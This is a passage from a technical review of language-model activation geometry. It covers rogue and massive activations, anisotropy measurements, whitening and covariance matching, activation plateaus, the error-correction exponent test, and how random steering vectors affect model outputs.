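2,500 ÷ 3,267 ≈ 0.77

although the two activations have nothing in common in 767 of their 768 coordinates.

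The rogue coordinate also changes the effect of a random push. The activation's length is about 57, so an isotropic random vector of the same length has a typical entry of 57/√768 ≈ 2.1. Adding it moves the rogue coordinate from 50 to roughly 48 or 52 and shifts every other coordinate by about two standard deviations, compared with one if there were no rogue coordinate (own calculations). The shift is larger because the steering coefficient measures the push relative to the activation's total length, and most of that length comes from a coordinate that is the same for every token.

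A constant coordinate raises all cosines by a similar amount, so it barely affects which pairs of tokens look most alike, unlike a coordinate that varies a lot. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore recomputed the cosines without the largest contributor and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained. They explained 97% in layer 11 of GPT-2, but only 5% in layer 11 of BERT and 3% in the last layer of XLNet, so cosine similarity in the BERT and XLNet layers depends almost entirely on one coordinate.

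The researchers then tested whether the model's predictions depend on the same coordinates. They set one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the rogue dimensions had almost no effect. In BERT the mismatch was smaller, and removing a rogue dimension often had more effect than removing an ordinary one. However, they zeroed each coordinate through LayerNorm's learned weights, which in GPT-2 act after the division by the standard deviation. The rogue coordinate therefore still helped set the scale of all the others, and the test could not measure that part of its influence.

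The values of rogue dimensions depend strongly on position and punctuation, and they stand out most at full stops and the first token of a text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the first tokens of two texts had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens at other positions.

Standardising largely corrects for rogue dimensions. It subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

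zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ

Timkey and van Schijndel checked the result against human ratings of word similarity. Standardising the activations made cosines agree better with the ratings in all layers except BERT's early ones, and late layers then did about as well as middle ones. Subtracting the mean alone was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also have very high variance. So the activations still contained the meanings of words, but the rogue dimensions had kept the cosines from reflecting them.

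### Outliers that favour common words

The finding that models mostly ignore their rogue dimensions does not hold for all newer models. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median size over 50,000 text fragments was among the largest 1% of all values. This gave 4 to 38 outliers per model.

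Setting all the outliers to zero cut Llama-3-8B's accuracy at predicting the next word from 49.2% to 41.8%, and that of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 49.9% to 32.2%. Removing equally many random coordinates changed accuracy by at most 0.1%. With only the outliers left, Llama-3-8B predicted just 150 different tokens, mostly very common ones such as "in" and the comma. The outliers appear to supply a default guess, which the other coordinates override when a rarer word fits the context better. But in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, removing the outliers lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points, so the importance of large coordinates can vary greatly between models.

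Earlier work also linked outliers to word frequency, but the direction of the link is unclear. Macocco and colleagues report that Puccetti and colleagues (2022) found larger outliers in BERT's hidden layers for more frequent input words. Removing those outliers made BERT predict common words more often, the opposite of the later result. Macocco and colleagues suggest that differences in the type of model and the definition of an outlier may explain the conflict.

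### Massive activations

Some extreme values, which Mingjie Sun and colleagues called massive activations in 2024, occur only in a few tokens. They can be a thousand times the average value. They appear mostly in the middle layers, in a few coordinates of the first token or of tokens such as full stops and line breaks.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trace how they arise in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early MLP steps write the huge values, the residual stream carries them forward, and late steps add values of the opposite sign that cancel them. In Llama 2 7B, the second of 32 layers writes them and the 31st cancels them. The MLP step that writes them works roughly like

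output ≈ λ(s·h)²

where h is the normalised activation, s is a fixed direction and λ is very large. A token gets a massive activation if h points along s. The first token of a text nearly always does, because it can attend only to itself, which reduces attention to the same linear step in every text. More than 98% of the vocabulary produced a massive activation when placed first.

Other work agrees that the change is sudden but differs on its exact cause. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that massive activations start in a single layer. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that they appear once a single coordinate of the MLP step's input passes a threshold, and argues that an explanation from earlier that year fits only a few models.

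Normalisation turns all tokens with massive activations into nearly the same vector. Many attention heads attend to this vector by default when no other token is relevant, a pattern known as an attention sink. But attention sinks don't require the huge values. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an extra normalisation after each step, the largest value fell from 3,818 to 520. Attention sinks remained about as common, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell slightly from 10.1 to 9.8.

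Massive activations can distort the steering coefficient even for tokens that don't have them. Suppose one token in 30 has an activation 50 times as long as the rest. The average length is then 2.6 times that of an ordinary activation, and so is the length of a push with a coefficient of 1 (own calculation). Researchers can avoid this by leaving first tokens out of the average or by using the median length.

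### Is anisotropy inherent to transformers?

A common explanation for anisotropy is that training pushes the vectors of rare words in a shared direction, because the model keeps lowering the probability of words that do not occur. Other explanations are that attention itself or the Adam optimiser causes it.

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested the first explanation on models that read characters or bytes, which should suffer much less from rare words. All of them were clearly anisotropic in at least one layer, and those that also predict characters or bytes seemed even more so. In speech models, the average cosine was at least 0.2 in every layer. As BERT trained, the average query and average key in each attention head drifted in either the same or opposite directions. This made their dot products larger in magnitude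 and let the head concentrate its attention on fewer tokens, so on this account anisotropy is a by-product of learning to attend selectively.

However, Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, find that the larger Pythia models are isotropic. They also find that training adjusts the final LayerNorm of these models toward isotropy, and they argue that earlier theories gave insufficient reasons to expect anisotropy.

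One isotropic model family is enough to refute the claim that every transformer must be anisotropic, and Godey and colleagues had themselves found a vision transformer, MiT, that seemed isotropic. But the explanation based on the final LayerNorm does not show that Pythia's middle layers, where researchers usually steer, are isotropic. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found the same pattern of very long first-token activations in Pythia 6.9B as in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

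Training choices also affect this geometry. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 small models and found that batch size and weight decay strongly affect how evenly the output vectors use the available dimensions. Evenness did not reliably predict how well a model performed. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that switching off weight decay more than tripled the largest activation. Two models of similar ability can therefore have quite different geometry, so anyone using random vectors needs to measure it in the specific model and layer they are using.

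### Measurements on recent open models

The average cosine between activations is an incomplete measure of how evenly they spread. Suppose that half the activations equal some vector v and the other half equal −v. The average cosine is about 0, although the activations use only one dimension. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues argue in *IsoScore* that the average cosine is not a suitable measure of isotropy. It helps to also report how many directions are needed to account for most of the variance.

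*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports both for 21 models, using sentences in ten languages. The table shows one middle layer from each of five models.

| Model | Width | Average cosine | Directions for 90% of variance | Directions for 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 0.99 | 2 or fewer | 2 or fewer |
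| SmolLM3-3B | 2,048 | 0.99 | 2 or fewer | 2 or fewer |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 4,096 | 0.95 | 2 or fewer | 2 or fewer |
| XGLM-4.5B | 2,048 | 0.90 | 1,015 | 1,702 |
| OPT-6.7B | 4,096 | 0.99 | 2,144 | 3,477 |

Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B have the same average cosine but very different spreads. In OPT-6.7B, the activations share a large common component and vary around it in thousands of directions. In Qwen3-8B, nearly all the variance lies in one or two directions.

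Massive activations alone could produce the Qwen3 pattern. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* proves that a first token with a long enough activation creates one dominant direction. If one token in 30 has an activation 50 times as long as the rest, always in the same direction, that direction accounts for nearly 99% of the variance, even if the other 29 are isotropic (own calculation). The figures for Qwen3, SmolLM3 and BLOOM therefore describe ordinary tokens only if the sample excludes first tokens.

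This problem affects a measurement on Llama less, because it concerns what each layer adds to the residual stream. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that a layer's outputs cluster in about 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions. For different tokens, the cosine between the outputs of neighbouring layers averaged almost 0, with a standard deviation of 0.033. Isotropic vectors would have a standard deviation of 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions, and of 0.033 in about 940 (own calculation). By this measure, the space is uneven but far from two-dimensional.

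Directions along which activations vary little can hold important information. Holmström and colleagues trained probes to recognise which of ten languages a token came from. In many middle layers of Qwen3, SmolLM3 and BLOOM-7.1B, probes restricted to the two directions with the most variation did no better than chance, while probes restricted to all the other directions were right 96% to 99% of the time.

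### What an isotropic push does in an uneven space

Suppose that the activations of a 4,096-dimensional model vary around zero and have a typical length of R. Ten loud directions hold 90% of the squared length, and the other 4,086 directions share the remaining 10% equally. The standard deviations are

loud: √(0.9/10) × R = 0.3R

quiet: √(0.1/4,086) × R ≈ 0.005R

An isotropic random vector of length R shifts the activation by about R/√4,096 ≈ 0.016R in every direction. That is 0.05 standard deviations in a loud direction but 3.2 in a quiet one (own calculations). The activation's quiet components have a combined length of 0.32R, and the push adds a vector about three times as long to them. This interferes with any information in the quiet directions, such as the language of the text in Qwen3. Keeping the quiet shifts to one standard deviation would require a coefficient of about 0.32.

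A large common component has a similar effect. If activations have similar lengths and vary evenly around their mean, the varying part makes up a fraction 1 − A of the squared length. A push with a coefficient of 1 then shifts each direction by about

1/√(1 − A)

standard deviations. This is 1.4 for A = 0.5 and 10 for A = 0.99 (own derivation). If the average cosine for OPT-6.7B holds for individual tokens, an isotropic push as long as the activation would be very large relative to the normal variation. It would also take the activation well outside the cone, because the result has a cosine of only about 0.71 with the original, while unrelated activations have a cosine of 0.99 with each other.

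A shift of many standard deviations along a low-variance direction isn't necessarily harmful, since later layers may not respond to that direction. Lee and Heimersheim found that isotropic pushes change GPT-2-small's output less than covariance-matched pushes of the same length, which suggests that this model responds more strongly to high-variance directions.

### Whitening and covariance matching

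Researchers can correct for uneven spread either in the activations or in the push. Whitening, which the causal inner product of Park and colleagues applies to output vectors, can also be applied to activations. It subtracts their mean μ and multiplies the result by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix Σ:

z = Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ)

Standardising is a simpler version of whitening that ignores correlations between coordinates. In a small image model, *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) reports variances from 0.015 to 36.6 before whitening and almost exactly 1 afterwards.

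Covariance matching leaves the activations alone and changes the push to

v = Σ^(1/2)g

where the entries of g are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. The two methods fit together, because adding v to an activation and then whitening gives z + g, an isotropic push in the whitened space. In the example with ten loud directions, v has a typical length of R and shifts every direction, loud or quiet, by about one standard deviation. This restores the simple rule that holds for isotropic activations.

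Both methods measure change in units of the natural spread, so whitening gives directions with little spread the same weight as directions with a lot. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) shows the effect on CLIP, a model that represents images and text. The directions with the most spread supplied 66% of the vectors' size before whitening and 12% afterwards. In the example above, their share of the squared length would fall from 90% to 0.24% (own calculation). Whitening is an improvement if the directions with little spread hold information about language, but if they hold noise, cosines in the whitened space mostly measure noise.

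Covariance matching puts 90% of the push's squared length into the ten high-variance directions, so it loses the near-orthogonality that makes isotropic vectors useful. If a concept vector lies along one of these directions, its typical cosine with a covariance-matched vector is 0.3, compared with 0.016 for an isotropic one (own calculation). A covariance-matched control may therefore change the behaviour under study simply because it overlaps with the concept. Researchers can remove the overlapping component, but the control's covariance then no longer exactly matches that of the activations.

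Estimating the covariance also requires suitable data. At a width of 4,096, the matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and estimating it well takes many more tokens than there are dimensions. Relative errors in the smallest variances affect whitening the most. First tokens can also spoil the estimate because their activations can be massive. If one token in 30 has an activation 50 times as long as the rest, most covariance-matched vectors point almost exactly along the massive direction or against it, so they hardly test random directions.

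Even a good estimate captures only the mean and covariance. Lee and Heimersheim point out that real activations are probably more clustered than a normal distribution. Suppose a feature is absent from 99% of tokens and has a value of 10 in the rest. Its standard deviation is about 1, so a covariance-matched push of typical size shifts its value by about 1 and practically never by 10. Two real activations differ by 10 in this feature when exactly one of the tokens has it, which happens in about 2% of pairs (own calculations).

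## How later layers respond to random and meaningful perturbations

The calculations so far measure a push relative to the layer where it happens, but its effect on the output depends on the layers after it. To measure that effect, researchers change an activation, run the remaining layers, and compare the result with an undisturbed run on the same text.

### Perturbing one activation

Heimersheim and Mendel ran this experiment on GPT-2-small with 10-token passages of web text. They changed only the last token's activation, after the first of the model's 12 layers. In one version they added a vector, as in steering. In the other they rotated the activation without changing its length:

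x(θ) = cos θ · x + sin θ · ‖x‖ · u

where u is a vector of length 1 at a right angle to x, and θ is the angle of rotation. Because the length stays the same, any effect comes from the change of direction. The two versions are easy to compare. Adding a vector at a right angle to x with a steering coefficient of c turns x by arctan c, which is 14 degrees for c = 0.25, 45 degrees for c = 1 and 63 degrees for c = 2.

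They measured the effect on the output with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

KL = Σ P(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y))

where P(y) is the probability of the next token y in the undisturbed run and Q(y) is its probability after the push. If the undisturbed model is certain of one word, a KL divergence of 0.5 means that the push has cut that word's probability to 61% (own calculation). They also measured the distance between the late activations of the two runs.

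### Plateaus around real activations

When Heimersheim and Mendel rotated real activations in random directions, the KL divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. This region of little change is the activation plateau. A random vector added at a right angle to an activation would need a coefficient of 0.84 to turn it 40 degrees (own calculation).

A flat start alone doesn't show that real activations are special, because any smooth model produces one. The KL divergence is zero without a push and can never be negative, so it grows with the square of a small push. Heimersheim and Mendel therefore repeated the test from covariance-matched random starting points, and the KL divergence rose immediately.

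Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) confirmed the difference in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, using 1,000 pushes from each kind of starting point. They measured the distance between late activations, a measure that doesn't itself produce a flat start, and real activations again had the flatter plateaus. Heimersheim and Mendel warn that the explanation could be trivial, since GPT-2 may just behave oddly when given activations unlike its own.

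### The sensitive-directions result and its correction

Heimersheim and Mendel also compared directions by pushing a real activation either toward another real activation, taken from unrelated text, or toward a covariance-matched random one. The pushes toward real activations left the plateau earlier. Giglemiani and colleagues found the same gap. In their test, late activations changed fastest after a push of about 21 units toward a real activation, compared with about 26 units toward a random one. Typical activations were about 56 units long.

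This looked like evidence that the model responds more to meaningful directions than to random ones with the same statistics. But in both experiments, every push also subtracted part of the current activation x, a problem Lee and Heimersheim later corrected. To measure its effect, they added vectors at all token positions in the middle of GPT-2-small, using about 2 million tokens. Directions containing −x changed the output more than those without it, whether the targets were real or random. Without −x, real and covariance-matched random directions had almost the same effect. Heimersheim then expressed less confidence in the result on sensitive directions in a note added to the 2024 post.

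After this correction, the plateaus remained and isotropic random directions still had the weakest effect. Lee and Heimersheim also tested the directions of sparse autoencoder features. All had more effect than isotropic vectors, but some had less effect than covariance-matched ones, depending on the type of autoencoder and how many features it used at once. A researcher who compares a candidate concept vector only with isotropic vectors may therefore conclude that the candidate is special when a covariance-matched vector would have had as much effect.

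However, subtracting x does not fully explain the original gap. Real and covariance-matched targets have the same mean and covariance, so the directions toward them contain −x to about the same degree on average. In the rotation experiments, the subtraction makes no difference, because a rotation uses only the part of the direction perpendicular to x (own derivations). Lee and Heimersheim only added vectors. Whether rotating toward real activations has a stronger effect over millions of tokens remains open.

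### Very small pushes

For very small pushes, calculus can replace the experiment. Let L be the model's loss, which is high when it gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. A small push δ changes the loss by approximately

∇L·δ

where ∇L is the gradient, the vector of the loss's derivatives with respect to the activation's coordinates. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, computed this for GPT-2. From layer 3 onward, the loss was more sensitive along differences between real activations than along isotropic or covariance-matched random directions.

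This result and the near-tie that Lee and Heimersheim found can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because they concern different measurements. The gradient describes only how pushes too small to leave the plateau affect the probability of the correct next token. Lee and Heimersheim measured changes in all the probabilities, for pushes up to and beyond the typical distance between two activations. If both results are right, a real difference is special only when measured by the gradient.

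Olmo and colleagues also found that random pushes of the same length could differ by a factor of up to 1,000 in how much they changed the loss, depending on direction. Much of this spread may arise because the cosine between a random vector and the gradient is close to normally distributed, so some vectors are almost exactly perpendicular to the gradient. Among 600 isotropic vectors of equal length, the largest approximate effect on the loss would typically be more than 1,000 times the smallest (own calculation). For a given token, a single random control could therefore have almost no effect or several times the average effect.

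### Stable regions

If each real activation sits on a plateau, there must be boundaries where the output changes quickly. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for them by moving gradually from one real activation A to another, B, after the first layer. If F stands for the rest of the model, they measured

d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

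as α went from 0 to 1. They compared pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word. For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in", the output stayed nearly constant, jumped, and stayed nearly constant again. For pairs with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was almost a straight line.

Janiak and colleagues infer that the dissimilar prompts lie in different stable regions and the similar ones in the same region. Because they scaled every curve to end at 1, a straight line can still represent a small total change. The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was clearest in the smallest Qwen2 model (0.5 billion parameters) and weaker in larger ones.

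Janiak and colleagues then ran 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts through Qwen2 and OLMo models of up to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, while models with random weights had nearly straight curves. So the stable regions come from training rather than from the architecture alone. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

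The plateaus seem to come mainly from the MLPs. In 2025, researchers moved between pairs of activations in GPT-2 Large while holding either the attention outputs or the MLP outputs at their average along the path. Fixing the attention outputs had little effect on the plateaus, but fixing the MLP outputs removed them. A version of the model without LayerNorm had almost the same plateaus, although researchers had first trained it with LayerNorm, then removed LayerNorm and trained the model further. Normalisation is therefore not needed to maintain plateaus, though it might still help them develop.

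The MLP steps responded weakly to changes near the two real activations and strongly at the boundary between them. These responses multiply from layer to layer, so plateaus become flatter and boundaries sharper when more layers follow the push. Plateaus should therefore dampen steering less near the end of a model than near the beginning.

### Error correction in superposition

Superposition could explain why models learn plateaus. Because features overlap, each active feature adds a small error to many others. If these errors built up over dozens of layers, they would obscure which features were active. Kaarel Hänni and colleagues argued in 2024 that a network that computes with features in superposition must suppress these errors while preserving the signal from active features.

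On this account, a random push is harmless up to a point because it resembles many small errors, while a push along one feature resembles a real signal. Suppose later layers ignore any change in a feature below some threshold. With a million features, the largest cosine between a random push and any feature is about 0.08, as calculated earlier, so a random push would have to be about 12 times as long as a push along a single feature to cross the threshold (own calculation).

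Giglemiani and colleagues tested part of this account by building artificial activations out of sparse autoencoder features. They replaced each active feature in a real activation with another that was active about equally often, keeping the original feature's value. If a plateau required only a small number of active features, these activations should have had plateaus like those of real activations. Their plateaus were less pronounced, even when the researchers imitated the angles between the original features. Either the autoencoder had not found the features that the model uses, or plateaus depend on which features occur together.

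### The exponent p

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) ran a stricter test, comparing a push along one feature with an equally long push split between two. If error correction protects features in particular, the push along one feature should break the plateau earlier.

They worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For 30 short prompts, they rotated the last token's activation at layer 2 and measured the median distance between the perturbed and unperturbed activations at the second-to-last layer. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this distance exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest response the less responsive direction could produce. An earlier version with one threshold for all directions failed because sensitivity varied too much, by a factor of up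 to about 70 when measured by KL divergence.

Let v₁ and v₂ be the parts of a push that lie along two directions at right angles to each other and to the activation. The researchers assume that the response depends on

w₁|v₁|ᵖ + w₂|v₂|ᵖ

where the weights w₁ and w₂ describe how sensitive the model is to each direction. The plateau breaks when this sum reaches a fixed value. A mixing angle φ describes how the push is divided, with 0 degrees for the first direction alone, 90 degrees for the second alone and 45 degrees for an even mixture. If α₁ and α₂ are the plateau-breaking angles for the single directions and α(φ) is the angle for a mixture, then

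(sin α(φ) cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α(φ) sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1.

This is the equation of a superellipse. With both terms as coordinates, the plateau's boundary is a circle for p = 2 and approaches a square as p grows. The researchers measured α(φ) for many mixtures and chose the p that fitted best.

Suppose that each direction alone breaks the plateau at 20 degrees. For an even mixture, the equation gives

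sin α = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) × sin 20°.

The mixture also breaks the plateau at 20 degrees if p = 2. The angle rises to 21.3 degrees if p = 2.42, and it would be 28.9 degrees if p were infinite, in which case only the larger part would count (own calculations).

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured p for six kinds of direction. The contrastive directions are difference-in-means vectors for 33 concepts, including gender, wealth, natural languages and programming languages. The sparse autoencoder directions belong to the features most active on a sample of web text. The MELBO algorithm found the optimised directions by searching, without labelled examples, for those with the largest effect on a later layer.

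The other three kinds of direction serve as controls: principal components, which are the directions in which activations vary most; random-difference directions, each an average of 30 differences between unrelated activations; and isotropic random directions. The table's last column gives this report's own calculations of how much further an even mixture has to go, measured by the sine of the angle.

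| Kind of direction | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4.3% |
| Optimised (MELBO) | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3.3% |
| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 0.5% |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 0.5% |

The contrastive directions differ clearly from all three controls. The evidence for the optimised directions is weaker, because their interval almost reaches 2 and overlaps the controls' intervals. Even for the contrastive directions, the advantage is modest, since an even mixture needs only about 6% more push than a single direction.

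The contrastive directions also worked as steering vectors. Turning the activation toward low wealth made Gemma continue "The other day I met someone who" with a story about a person too poor to buy food. Turning it toward a mixture of the low-wealth and female directions produced a story about a homeless woman.

### Tests of the exponent

If p reflects closeness to real features, it should fall as a direction turns away from them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took 40 pairs of contrastive directions and tilted each direction step by step toward a random one. The median p fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0.

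The result for contrastive directions also held in five other models: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. It held when the researchers added vectors instead of rotating, pushed at later layers, changed the threshold, or measured the output probabilities instead of late activations. Mean values ranged from 2.24 to 2.63.

The method was also tested on a toy network whose features are known, because nobody knows the true features of a language model. The network receives an input with two active features plus noise and has to remove the noise. It has fewer neurons than features (1,024 for 8,192 in one version), so it has to work in superposition. For true features, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell toward 2 as the directions turned toward random ones. For directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true features, p was between 2.3 and 2.6. The values of p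 in language models could therefore come from contrastive directions that only roughly match features with a higher p.

In the version with 8,192 features, pushes along single features broke the plateau at lengths of 4.1 to 4.3. Pushes along an even mixture of two features broke it at 4.7, and pushes in random directions at 5.9. Random pushes needed to be only about 1.4 times as long as single-feature pushes, even in a network that clearly corrects errors. If each feature simply had its own threshold, we would expect a much larger gap. One likely reason the gap is small is that the researchers measured the total change in the output, and many small changes can add up to a large total.

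The toy network differs from a language model in many ways. It has two layers and an unusual activation function, and the researchers tuned only two numbers in it instead of training its weights. They treat it as a check on the method and don't rely much on the exact values.

### Other explanations

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim discuss two alternatives to error correction. Plateaus might reflect a general robustness that models learn during training, whether or not they compute in superposition. Or real activations might lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, and later layers might move activations that are slightly off that surface back onto it. In that case, features need not be fixed directions. The difference in p between contrastive and control directions would still need an explanation, but it would no longer be evidence for superposition.

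A high p also does not prove that a direction is a feature. In preliminary experiments, a search for the directions with the highest p turned up some that did not otherwise behave like features.

In a later post, Ferreira da Silva applied the test to J-lens, a method from Anthropic that assigns a direction to each token. In Qwen3.6-27B, the test did not identify 100 pairs of J-lens directions for Chinese words as privileged, although it did identify contrastive directions as privileged. Because J-lens had performed well in other respects, Ferreira da Silva became less confident in both J-lens and the exponent test. It is therefore unclear how often the test gives a p near 2 for directions that the model uses.

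### Why p = 2 does not mean "no effect"

It would be easy to read the value of 2.03 for random directions as evidence that random vectors do nothing. A case with two directions shows why that is wrong. Suppose that the plateau breaks when

v₁² + v₂² = 1.

A push of length 1 breaks the plateau whether it is along the first direction, the second, or any mixture of the two. If the exponent were 4 instead, a push along either direction alone would still break the plateau at length 1, but an even mixture would need a length of 1.19 (own calculation).

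The exponent also doesn't measure how sensitive the model is. If two random directions and their mixtures all break the plateau at the same angle, p is 2, whether that angle is 10 degrees or 60. The equation divides out the single-direction angles, which would show whether random vectors are harmless.

An example with unequal weights shows why Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim consider p = 2 incompatible with error correction that favours features. If the plateau breaks when 4v₁² + v₂² = 1, the first direction breaks it at length 0.5, the second at length 1 and an even mixture at 0.63 (own calculation). The mixture breaks the plateau at a shorter length than the second direction does, so the model cannot favour both directions over their mixtures. In general, a response with p = 2 has at most as many independent sensitive directions as the activation has coordinates, which is too few if there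 are many more features than coordinates.

Isotropic random vectors almost inevitably give a value near 2, because a mixture of two of them, rescaled to length 1, is itself an isotropic random vector. The mixture should break the plateau at about the same angle as the two originals, however strongly the model favours its features (own derivation). Much the same applies to random-difference directions, because averages of 30 differences are nearly normally distributed. These two controls show that the method does not produce high values by itself, but they are weak evidence about how random vectors affect the model. The principal components are a more informative control, since a mixture of two of them is not another principal component.

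Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested random vectors more directly by measuring response curves in Gemma-2-9B. They compared the response to each of two contrastive directions, wealth and gender, with the median response to 10 isotropic random directions. At every angle, the contrastive direction had a larger effect on most of the 30 prompts. At some angles, though, that majority was as small as 63%, so the median random response was at least as large for roughly a third of prompts.

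### Where perturbed activations go

Later layers might correct a disturbed activation by restoring the original or by turning it into something else. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added a steering vector and compared the activations at each layer with those from an undisturbed run. Over later layers, the cosine similarity between the two returned toward 1, and their difference along the steering vector shrank exponentially.

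The rising cosine on its own is weak evidence that later layers correct the push. Later layers add outputs to both runs, so a fixed difference becomes a smaller share of the total. If the part the two runs have in common grows to three times its length, the cosine for a push with an initial coefficient of 1 rises from 0.71 to 0.95 without any correction (own calculation). The shrinking difference along the added vector is better evidence, because it means later layers cancel part of the push.

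There may be no sharp threshold for very small disturbances. *Chaos in reason* (2026) followed small disturbances of one token through a model. They grew quickly in the first layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank near the end. In the middle layers, their size was almost exactly proportional to that of the original disturbance. This suggests that a small disturbance on a plateau may still have a weak effect.

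Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, rotated activations from Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B at constant length around circles and measured how much the next layers stretched or compressed each part of the circle. They found that real activations sit in basins, where later layers compress differences relative to the surrounding regions. For rotations toward random directions, the stretching was greatest at about 90 degrees. Adding a random vector at a right angle to an activation always turns it by less than 90 degrees, though a coefficient of 2 already turns it by 63 degrees.

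Two real activations usually lay in separate basins with a barrier of high stretching between them, while two covariance-matched artificial activations mostly shared one basin with no barrier. A simple classifier using only the barrier's height could rank a real pair above an artificial one in 94% to 98% of comparisons, depending on the model. Covariance-matched vectors thus copy the overall spread of activations but miss much of the structure that later layers respond to.

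Finlayson and colleagues also replaced activations entirely with random vectors, which is close to the goal of unlearning toward a random target. As these vectors passed through Llama's layers, their length grew very fast at first, then slowly, and then approached the growth rate of real activations. The researchers interpret this as movement into more natural regions of activation space. This movement cannot restore the original token's information, because the random vectors contain none of it, but it could help keep the model's text coherent while its content changes.

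Steering with a concept vector may work by moving an activation from one basin to another. In Llama 3.1 8B, English and Chinese text occupied different basins. Adding the difference between their average activations made the most likely next token Chinese in 59% of cases. The best fixed strength raised this to 68%, and choosing a strength for each token that put the activation in the Chinese basin raised it to 69%. On web text from a different source, choosing the strength for each token raised the share from 75% to 78%. Using the basins to choose a strength was therefore consistently but only slightly better than ordinary tuning.

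### Separating direction from distance

Rotating an activation keeps its length constant, but a larger rotation moves it further. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) therefore compared rotating an activation toward a random direction with changing only its length, moving it the same distance in both cases. They applied these changes to every token at eight consecutive layers of Pythia-410M, where activations are typically 15 to 25 units long.

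Moving an activation 1 unit by rotating it raised the loss by 0.37, while changing its length by 1 unit raised the loss by only 0.009. At 5 units, the increases were 3.76 and 0.70. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports a similar contrast for one part of the residual stream, where scrambling directions disrupted the output far more than reducing magnitude. We would expect this contrast if normalisation removes most changes in length.

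However, the pattern does not hold for every task or model. In Pythia-410M, changes of length at 5 units lowered accuracy on subject–verb agreement by 20.4 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for rotation. In TinyLlama, changes of length raised the loss about five times as much as rotation did at small distances. Vardhan and Teja suggest this is because TinyLlama uses RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm. But RMSNorm also removes differences in length, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

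Their experiment also shows that plateaus may give little protection when researchers change many activations at once. For an activation 20 units long, a distance of 5 is a rotation of about 14 degrees (own calculation), well inside the 40-degree plateau in GPT-2-small. Yet rotations of this size nearly doubled Pythia's loss, from 4.11 to about 7.9. Besides using a different model, Heimersheim and Mendel changed only one token at one layer, while Vardhan and Teja changed every token at eight layers. By the last of these layers, the activations were 36 units from where they would have been. Steering usually involves only one layer but often every token, so researchers have to measure its effects in the text that the model writes.

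## What random steering does to tone, content and task performance

Across experiments, the effect of steering a model with random vectors has ranged from nothing measurable to a visible change in most trials. The experiments differ in the size and number of vectors and in how researchers looked for a change.

### The first random controls

Turner and colleagues tried random vectors in GPT-2-XL because their steering vectors were surprisingly long. They drew a vector from a normal distribution, gave it the same length as "Anger" minus "Calm" at each token position, and added it at layer 20 of 48. At a multiplier of 1, the random vector was nearly as long as the activations, so its steering coefficient was almost 1.

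Adding a random vector did not much change the kind of text the model wrote. Given the prompt "I think you're", the unsteered model wrote about getting a "newbie into programming", and the steered model wrote about a changelog on GitHub. With a vector ten times as long, the outputs changed noticeably but were still about as coherent as unsteered text. The researchers saw little effect from the shorter vector "over many runs", but they do not say how many random vectors they used.

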